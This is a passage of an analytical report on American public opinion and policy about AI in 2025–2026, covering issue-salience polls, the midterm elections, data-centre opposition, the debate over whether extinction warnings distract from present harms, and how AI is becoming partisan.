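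Some pollsters name AI as one of several issues and ask people to choose among them. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked American voters to pick the country's biggest issue from a list of 16, and then the second biggest. One per cent picked AI first, and 4 per cent picked it first or second. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in closely contested districts what Congress should make its top priority. In May 2026, when Navigator first offered AI as an answer, 1 per cent chose it.

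These results rule out one explanation for Gallup's low figure, that people care about AI but don't think of it unprompted. Respondents still chose other issues when Echelon and Navigator reminded them of AI.

Here is how AI fares as the question changes, with two further results from an October poll on the midterm elections:

| What the pollster asked about | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The most important problem, with no list (technology) | 1% |
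| The biggest issue on a list of 16 | 1% |
| The two biggest issues on that list | 4% |
| AI as one of the most important issues for their vote | 35% |
| New AI laws as a high priority for Congress | about 40% |
| Concern that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Importance of guardrails for AI | 91% |

A campaigner who quotes the bottom row and a sceptic who quotes the top row can both be accurate. The top rows are a better guide to what will decide an election, and the bottom rows to how people might react if a government proposed a rule.

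### AI in the midterm elections

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 decided which party would control each chamber of Congress. In October, pollsters asked Americans to rate issues one at a time, so a respondent could call every issue important. The economy came first, or tied for first, in each poll. In the Pew Research Center's poll, 84 per cent of registered voters called it very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The economy, health care and the war with Iran led Gallup's list (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

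The October poll in the table came from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It surveyed 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports the results, which put AI at 35 per cent, far behind the leading issues. It also reports Gallup's figures for Iran and for the construction of data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems. Gallup's figures for the economy and health care are from Khatib's *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (2026).

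| Subject | Named unprompted (Gallup, July) | Extremely important to vote (Gallup, October) | Among the most important for vote (AP-NORC, October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 28% (all economic problems) | 50% | 85% |
| Health care | 4% | 50% | 69% |
| War with Iran | 3% (war in the Middle East) | 47% | 64% |
| AI | under 0.5% (technology) | 30% (data-centre construction) | 35% |

On the open question, 4 per cent of people name health care, although half of voters call it extremely important, so a low figure there doesn't mean that the public thinks a subject is unimportant. AI scores lower than health care on every measure, but the size of the gap varies a lot. People name health care at least eight times as often as technology on the open question, while in AP-NORC's ratings health care gets only about twice as much support as AI.

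Ratings narrow the gap because people give the top answers to many issues. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports the percentage of voters who told Pew that each of six issues was very important: the economy (84), the future of democracy (73), health care (68), education (62), immigration (59) and foreign policy (57). These add up to 403, so the average voter called about four of the six very important. Someone who told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues for their vote had probably said the same about several others.

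AP-NORC also asked registered voters what should be a high priority for the next Congress. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 chose lowering the cost of living and about 7 in 10 chose ending the war. About half chose reducing the deficit, and about half chose finding common ground between the parties. New laws on AI came next, chosen by about 4 in 10, the same share as investigating the Trump administration. About 2 in 10 chose supporting the president's agenda.

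That ordering doesn't fit the complaint very well. Voters ranked AI laws well below prices and a war, but no lower than the Democrats' most obviously partisan item, and above the Republicans'.

### Which issues rank above AI

Culture-war issues mostly rank low on these lists, which suggests that they haven't taken AI's place in people's minds. In Echelon's June survey, the leading first choices were the cost of living (29 per cent), political corruption (14), the state of democracy (13), and jobs and the economy (10). Abortion got 2 per cent and race relations 1 per cent, the same as AI. When second choices are included, AI was slightly ahead of both. In Navigator's survey, transgender issues rounded to zero.

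Immigration is the main exception, since for many people it is partly a dispute about identity. In Echelon's survey, 7 per cent of people chose it first, and it has reached 20 per cent on Gallup's open question. Gallup's large category for the government and poor leadership is harder to classify. Some people who give this answer may be complaining about corruption or incompetence in general. Others may dislike whoever is in power, and in May 2026, under a Republican president, Democrats gave this answer more often than Republicans.

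The share model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much attention AI could gain if immigration, race relations, moral decline and abortion disappeared as issues. In July, Gallup recorded about 130 answers for every 100 people, and these four issues made up about 23 of them. If people spread those 23 answers over the remaining problems in proportion to their current shares, an issue with 1 per cent would rise to about 1.2 per cent. If all complaints about the government vanished too, it would rise to about 1.6 per cent.

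This calculation covers only what people name as problems. Culture-war stories, which Noy and Rao found to be common on cable news, could still take airtime from AI there even if few viewers consider them the country's biggest problem. But among the problems people name, prices compete with AI for attention much more than the culture war does.

Americans are also unusually preoccupied with politics. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) put an open question to about 1,000 adults in each of 107 countries and areas between March and October 2025. The main concerns worldwide were the economy, work, governance and safety. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) adds that the United States was one of only nine countries where politics came first, and that only Taiwan had a significantly higher share naming it. If political quarrels do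 take attention from AI, the effect may therefore be stronger in the United States than in most places, where AI competes for attention mainly with jobs and the economy.

### Data centres

AI has become an issue in American campaigns mainly because of data centres. Local opponents complain about noise, falling property values, water and electricity use, and higher bills. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites Annenberg polls in which opposition rose from 49 per cent early in 2026 to 61 per cent that summer. In Pew's autumn survey, 61 per cent of voters said they disliked elected officials who support building data centres in their area, and 8 per cent said they liked them. Quinnipiac found that 72 per cent would oppose an AI data centre in their own community.

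Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac University, told EconoTimes that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". A building gives people a specific decision to oppose and an official to blame. It also ties AI to the cost of living, the subject voters care about most. AI may be gaining attention from concern about prices, much as the recession gained attention from other news in Zhu's study.

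Thirty per cent of voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote, though the figure alone doesn't show whether they supported or opposed it. Some of them may form an issue public like those on gun control. More attention to data centres could help AI safety writers, but it doesn't necessarily bring more attention to the dangers they rank highest, because people can fight a data centre over its water supply without any view on whether the systems inside it are safe.

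### What congressional staff think voters want

Amodei's complaint was about policymakers, and polls of voters don't measure policymakers' attention. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) provides an indirect measure. In April 2026 it asked senior congressional staff which issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms, and let them choose three. Inflation and the cost of living were chosen by 93 per cent, the economy by 74 per cent and health care by 37 per cent. AI and data centres were chosen by 6 per cent, with almost no difference between the parties.

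That was a fair estimate of AI's salience, since 4 per cent of Echelon's voters put AI among their top two issues. But staff seem to have underestimated concern about democracy. Only 5 per cent of them chose voting rights and protecting democracy, while 22 per cent of Echelon's voters put the state of democracy in their top two. Their low figure for AI may therefore reflect some luck as well as a good sense of public opinion.

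A member of Congress who relies on this advice has little electoral reason to spend scarce committee time on AI. But the survey doesn't measure how much time members actually spend on it. They can work on a subject because they think it matters, because a company lobbies them or because their committee is responsible for it. The number of hearings and bills on AI would be a more direct measure, though an ignored bill would count the same as one that occupied the leadership for months.

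### The surge of September 2026

Public attention to the risks of AI surged after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, covered the episode in its newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 per cent, although he judged current models to be low-risk.

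Quinnipiac conducted its poll from 24 to 27 September, and its release mentions "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The poll found that 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, but the release gives no earlier result for that question, so we can't tell from it whether the warnings increased concern. The only result it compares with an earlier poll is that 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from March.

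Gallup's open question shows no jump either, with technology at 1 per cent in both August and September. This is weak evidence because Gallup began its September interviews on the first of the month, so many people may have answered before the warnings spread. A rise to 2 per cent would also be hard to distinguish from chance, since with about 1,000 interviews a result of 1 per cent has a standard error of roughly 0.4 percentage points after allowing for Gallup's weighting. A rise to 4 or 5 per cent, like the one for war in the Middle East in March, would be much easier to detect.

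These polls give little sign that the surge in attention in September 2026 changed people's views of AI, since the one repeated measure of worry about it hardly moved. They can't show whether the surge changed people's priorities. Worry about climate change similarly held steady during the pandemic, when attention to it fell. Part of the AI surge may have come from people who already followed AI closely. The question about daily life may also have missed a change, because people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do them more harm in their daily lives.

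AP-NORC's poll began on 8 October, weeks after the resignation. It found that about a third of Americans counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. Without an earlier result for the same question, it is unclear whether the surge raised that figure or whether the figure had already begun to fall back.

A peak in public concern can pass within months, even after a much more shocking event. In June 2022, shortly after a gunman attacked an elementary school in Uvalde, Texas, 55 per cent of American voters told Gallup that gun policy was extremely important to their vote, which tied it with the economy for first place. By October the figure had fallen by 17 points (Gallup, 2022). Congress had passed a gun law in the meantime, and some voters may have felt that the government had dealt with the problem. The September warnings about AI involved no comparable disaster, and AI never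 reached the top of voters' lists.

Monthly polls are too infrequent to track a surge that might last only a week or two. Daily counts of news stories and internet searches would better show when this one peaked and how long it lasted. The counts would also have to separate stories about extinction from those about data centres, jobs or share prices, because a steady total could hide a large shift between topics.

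## Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Since 2023, many researchers have argued that warnings of human extinction take headlines, money and lawmakers' time away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and badly paid work. This is a smaller version of claim 1, in which one worry about AI crowds out another. Unlike claim 1, it can be assessed using experiments about AI itself.

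### The argument of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Two months later, prominent scientists and the heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

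The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan answered the letter in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023). For each danger in the letter, they named one they thought more real. They worried less about floods of propaganda than about people trusting a chatbot's mistakes. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 personal finance articles and later found errors in 41 of them. In response to the letter's question about whether machines should take every job, they pointed to the workers paid less than two dollars an hour to filter toxic material for ChatGPT. They wrote that fears of extinction had "sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources" from pressing problems such as security flaws.

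They also thought the letter helped the companies it was meant to restrain, because it made their products sound immensely powerful and gave them an excuse for secrecy. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this point in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (Scientific American, 2023), which accused corporate laboratories of steering regulators towards imaginary scenarios and away from wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care.

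Bender also co-wrote a well-known paper on the risks of language models, which the pause letter cited. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), she and her co-authors asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

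The distraction argument is weakest in what it says about companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the argument as a series of premises and questions each step. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the hype and investment around AI than talk of extinction, which critics blame. Even if such talk did attract investors, that wouldn't by itself reduce anyone's work on present harms. Companies have also made the distraction argument themselves. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges".

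### The complaint in reverse

People who fear a catastrophe often make the opposite complaint, that bias and misinformation take up attention that should go to the loss of control over AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on extinction risk, has complained that small modern problems derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists grievances on both sides. Safety researchers worry that fixing algorithmic harms alone would be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Ethics researchers reply that the safety camp is better organised, recruits more students and gets more of its people into influential positions. Some safety researchers deny that this imbalance exists.

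The usual names for the camps, "AI ethics" and "AI safety", are misleading, because protecting future generations is an ethical aim and a wrongful arrest threatens the safety of the person arrested. Bristow and colleagues think the camps disagree mainly about the probability of uncontrollable AI, which ethics researchers generally consider very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The camps also differ in values. Safety research tends to aim at protecting the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, while ethics research gives priority to people who are already worst off.

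Whether something counts as a distraction depends on how big one judges the risks to be. Suppose a regulator moves ten investigators from biased hiring software to the risk of losing control of AI. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten will call the move overdue, but it will seem absurd to someone who puts it at one in a billion. Data on attention can't settle that dispute, but they can show whether staff, news coverage or public concern shifted at all.

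### What extinction headlines did to people's worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the argument on the public in three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with preregistered hypotheses. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

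One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have if they happened. If extinction headlines distract people, they should lower the ratings for present harms. These were their effects:

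| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
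| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The values in the last column are adjusted for the number of tests, because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses and, with that many, a few will look significant by chance. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

Six of the seven estimates for present harms went up, though only one of the increases is clearly more than chance. The seventh, in the second experiment, fell by 0.42 points. This is plausible, since a biased hiring tool may seem a smaller problem to someone who has just read about human extinction. But the third experiment found no fall, and it had more participants and asked them to rate every statement instead of one picked at random. Its P-value implies a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so it could have missed a small drop but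 probably not one of 0.42. Half the participants in the second experiment were British and all those in the third were American, so the drop might still be real in Britain.

Overall, the extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. People also thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

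Participants in the study read five headlines on one occasion, and years of coverage could have a different effect. Rating risks didn't force them to choose between them, and the ratings measured worry, which can hold steady while attention falls, as happened with climate change during the pandemic. Participants were also members of the public, who don't have to allocate a budget or legislative time. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025), Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but not in institutions.

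The result also doesn't answer the safety camp's complaint, because headlines about bias might reduce worry about extinction even if extinction headlines don't reduce worry about bias.

### Which messages people choose

Forcing people to choose between messages comes closer to measuring attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

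Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Their best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24. If extinction messages are so much less appealing than messages about jobs and children, they are unlikely to be distracting the general public from concrete harms.

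A forced ranking must put some theme last, though, even if that theme worries most people, as extinction did in Quinnipiac's September poll. A theme's rank can also depend on how its three messages are worded. One message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. Without it, people picked that theme as most and least compelling about equally often.

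People may choose a message without acting on it. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but tended to think retraining was up to them, so they rarely connected the problem to politics.

The researchers also have an interest in the result. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and another author works for the campaign agency Blue State. They take extinction seriously, and they argue that campaigns about jobs and children will create public demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. Their result supports this strategy, so it would be more convincing if someone without that interest replicated it. They also ran the test 11 months before the extinction warnings of September 2026, which may have changed the ranking.

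### What happened after the warnings of 2023

On most of the available measures, people working on present harms did not lose attention, money or influence after the spring of 2023. This is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts institutions from those harms.

Google searches for prominent critics and their organisations generally stayed about as common after the warnings, or became more common. Several critics, including Bender and Narayanan, also gained Twitter followers faster. In a simple statistical model of searches since January 2022, meant to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally, interest in extinction had no clear effect on searches for 10 of 14 topics. The estimated effect was positive for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software, and negative for copyright and "AI ethics". The model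 assumes that no other event affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe in a year full of product launches and hearings. Searches for copyright are also a poor measure, because people look it up for many reasons unrelated to AI.

Grants didn't stop either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. But foundations take months to decide on grants, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the warnings. Foundations might also have given more if there had been no warnings.

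In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing ones shifts resources and "legislative attention". President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of that month, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more speculative risks, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called fears about human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

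Narayanan has since said that he was "wrong about the distraction argument". He changed his mind about public opinion and about the coalitions that lobby for policy. In his view, the ethics and safety coalitions have often benefited from each other's efforts, starting with Biden's order, though they are generally unwilling to work together.

The best evidence that warnings of extinction do distract from present harms is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Of its four roundtables on risks, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers argued that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms.

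### Shared remedies and fixed room

Some people in both camps see little reason to compete. Bristow and colleagues point out that both camps blame competitive pressure and a lack of accountability at AI companies, and support many of the same policies. Some safety writers add that learning about one danger from AI usually makes the others more believable, which would fit the rise of 0.18 in Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. For example, a law that protects whistleblowers at AI companies could help expose a biased product or a dangerous one.

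The best reply is that worry can grow, but a summit, a bill or a budget has limited room. How much present harms lose depends on what they compete with. A legislature with 100 hours of committee time might spend 4 on present harms from AI, 1 on extinction and 95 on everything else. If extinction gets two more hours, taken from all other subjects in proportion to their time, present harms lose about five minutes. If the two hours come out of the five for AI, present harms lose half their time. If the warnings persuade the legislature to spend more time on AI as a whole, present harms could gain.

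The summit resembled the case in which AI's share is fixed, because its subject was AI from the start. Research conferences can be similar. One of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) felt that a conference meant for both camps still favoured safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". The camps also have few personal ties that might help them share such conferences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that more than 80 per cent of research collaborations stayed within one camp.

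In American government, extinction doesn't seem to have taken much of the room. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used a language model to classify 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. These are some of their counts:

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
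|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |

Few documents discuss labour harms, as critics say, but hardly more discuss AI pursuing its own goals, the danger at the centre of many extinction warnings. Discrimination appears in more than twice as many documents as either topic. Dangerous capabilities appear more often than discrimination, but that category includes misuse by people, such as building weapons.

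The counts combine six years, so they can't show whether the mix changed after the 2023 warnings. They also give a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order, and leave out general discrimination or employment laws that apply to AI without mentioning it.

American states have also passed more laws on present harms than on the safety of the most advanced models. *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 AI laws that states enacted in 2025. Sixty-seven dealt with deepfakes, and only two, in California and New York, dealt with the safety of the most advanced models. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts another 109 by 1 July 2026, including 14 on companion chatbots. Illinois passed a bill on catastrophic risks in 2026, which Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes as the third of its kind.

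Hopes for AI may be getting more attention than fears of extinction. Of the state policy documents that *Regulating AI* (2026) examined, 83 per cent discussed the benefits of AI for government services and 58 per cent discussed the risks.

Efforts to address one present harm, discrimination by algorithms, did weaken in 2026. Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against it, and Colorado legislators greatly narrowed the law they had passed in 2024. Extinction warnings are an unlikely cause, because so few states were legislating on catastrophic risk. Pressure from the Trump administration is more plausible. In December 2025 the administration set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome, but said it would leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and data centres. States legislated heavily on both over the following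 months.

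## How AI becomes a partisan issue

Claim 2 is that AI becomes part of existing partisan disputes once it gets attention. This has partly happened in the United States. Democrats and Republicans increasingly disagree about whether to trust the government and AI companies with AI, but most people in both parties still want safety to come before innovation.

### How an issue acquires sides

A new issue usually starts without party positions. Most people know little about it, and their views don't closely follow party lines. Then leaders take sides, perhaps because a vote is coming or because they see an advantage over their opponents. Supporters use the leaders' statements as party cues, or signals of where a party or its leaders stand, to form their own views. This can be a sensible shortcut for a voter who generally agrees with one party and has no time to read a bill on AI. Eventually the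 position may become a mark of identity, as it has for many Americans on climate change, and anyone who abandons it risks looking disloyal.

American leaders have started to take sides on AI. At an international AI summit in Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, the theme of an earlier summit. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) cites the speech as a sign that the parties' early cooperation on AI is weakening. The government's AI Safety Institute has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and President Trump has issued orders against "woke AI".

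Leaders may matter less than this account suggests, because voters already have values that bear on a new issue. Someone who distrusts regulators does not need a cue from a party leader to dislike the idea of an AI regulator. If values drive the change, opinion should divide as soon as people understand what is at stake, and the division should survive a change of president. If leaders drive it, opinion should divide after they take sides, and each party's voters could have ended up with the view the other party's voters now hold.

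The legal scholar Dan Kahan compared public reactions to two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. American health officials added the hepatitis B vaccine to the routine childhood schedule in the 1990s. Most parents heard about it from their child's doctor, and there was little political conflict. When the HPV vaccine arrived in 2006, its manufacturer campaigned for state laws requiring it for schoolgirls. Many parents first heard about it from political news, as a fight over sex and parental rights, and opinion divided. The parents' values were much the same in both cases, so values alone can't explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because babies get the hepatitis B vaccine, while the HPV vaccine was for girls near adolescence, which made the link with sex harder to ignore.

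In *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026), a preregistered experiment, American adults read about the same novel vaccine. Some read only accurate information and others read misinformation, in some cases followed by a correction from either Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made people think the vaccine was more harmful, and this effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. The correction reduced that belief only when it came from leaders of the reader's own party, and this was equally true of both parties.

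That is good evidence that leaders can change what their supporters believe about something new. It is weaker evidence that leaders caused the real split over vaccines in the 2010s, because the experiment was run after that split, and by 2026 people had already distrusted the other party on vaccines for years.

Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on AI. The closest evidence is *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious. The firm told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Because the argument used all three names at once, it is unclear whether conservatives were rejecting the warning itself or the people who gave it. People supported the six policies tested, including a "kill switch" for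 AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### What divides legislators

The values account does better with politicians. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT existed and before national leaders had said much about AI. They got answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states. Sixty-five per cent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. On other questions the parties were much further apart:

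| Legislators' view | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Governments need to regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating work | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in online recommendations | 53% | 48% |
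| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

The largest gaps are on policing, weapons and the role of government, where the parties disagreed long before AI. Legislators seem to have applied their existing views to a new tool. The survey shows that parties can disagree about AI without cues from their leaders about it. Cues may still matter, because the existing views may have come from party leaders years earlier.

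The agreement in the table is less certain than the disagreement. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 legislators. Fewer than 2 per cent replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The sample included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups that small, a gap of less than about 16 percentage points could easily be chance, and a real gap of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. The gaps of 33 and 36 points on policing and weapons are much too large to dismiss as chance.

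### Four triggers in four statehouse cases

Jacobson and colleagues also followed AI laws through hearings and votes in three states. They identified four things that can trigger a partisan fight: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which policy field the bill falls into. This is how the problem and the tool varied (the two Illinois measures count as one case):

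| Measure | Problem its sponsors stressed | Main tool | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, risk scores for defendants | Secrecy | Public access to how the software works | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI in video job interviews | Privacy and transparency | Notice and consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois 2021, amendment on AI in hiring | Racial bias | Reporting applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans opposed |
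| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Discrimination | Testing and reporting by insurers | Party line |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several, including discrimination | Pause on new purchases by police and schools | Some Republicans in favour |

The Idaho bill is a good example because its supporters avoided all four triggers. It dealt with software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial.

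The bill's supporters first argued that software used to help decide who went to jail was racially biased. Opponents disputed this, and a defence lawyers' association argued that cash bail, which the software might help replace, was a far more serious injustice. The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then shifted the argument to secrecy, because nobody outside the companies could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators of either party found it much harder to defend a secret formula.

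The policy tool changed with the problem. The original bill required evidence that the software was free of bias, but people questioned whether anyone could provide it. Legislators dropped that requirement and kept the one for public access to the documents behind the software, with no exemption for trade secrets.

The groups involved didn't take their usual sides either. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, helped to draft the bill. Its members lose business when courts release people without bail, so they had a commercial reason to want rules for the software. In the survey, Republican legislators gave more weight to the views of private companies than Democrats did, and here an established industry was asking them for regulation.

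The bill's supporters also moved it out of criminal justice. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over software that Idaho had used to make decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Legislators who had opposed the bill became interested, because the subject was now the government's use of software on its citizens. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", looking for the policy field where a proposal will meet the least resistance.

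In Colorado's 2021 insurance debate, every trigger made conflict more likely. The stated problem was discrimination. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups testified for the bill, while ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for radical changes. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines.

A year later the same legislature passed a tougher kind of rule, a pause on buying facial recognition systems. Some Republicans who had spoken against the insurance bill voted for it, which shows that Republicans do not always reject strong regulation. Six academics supported the bill and only two witnesses testified against it, one from the facial recognition company Clearview AI. The bill covered schools as well as the police, so it wasn't purely about crime.

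Avoiding a partisan fight can mean accepting a weaker law. Before its unanimous vote, the Idaho bill lost the part that mattered most to anyone who thought racial bias was the main danger. In Illinois, the Democratic representative Flowers argued that telling applicants about the software would do little about discrimination and might help employers justify using it. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of this agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats saw a weak rule as a first step and Republicans saw it as a way to prevent a stronger one. When Illinois Democrats sought an amendment as the next step two years later, some Republicans left the coalition, even though the amendment had no means of enforcement.

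The cases can't show how much each trigger matters, because the bills differed in several ways at once. Jacobson and colleagues also chose only measures that passed, which excludes any bill that failed because of partisanship. They expect agreement to become harder as AI companies improve their lobbying and legislators move from notices to stricter rules.

### How far the public has split

Several polls have repeated the same question over time. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) covers general concern about AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report on confidence in the government and in companies. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares ideologies rather than parties. The gap in the last column is the figure for Democrats or liberals minus the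 figure for Republicans or conservatives:

| Measure | Earlier result | Latest result | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Dem. 46%, Rep. 59% (2023) | Dem. 51%, Rep. 50% (June 2025) | −13 to +1 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | Dem. 54%, Rep. 70% (2024) | Dem. 74%, Rep. 61% (February 2026) | −16 to +13 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | Dem. 59%, Rep. 60% (2024) | Dem. 65%, Rep. 53% (February 2026) | −1 to +12 |
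| Concerned about AI ending humanity | Lib. 42%, Con. 45% (2023) | Lib. 61%, Con. 44% (September 2026) | −3 to +17 |

On all four measures, the American left has become more wary of AI relative to the right. In the top row, the parties were almost equally concerned in June 2025, but Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. Republican concern had fallen by 9 points in two years, while Democratic concern had risen from 31 per cent in 2021.

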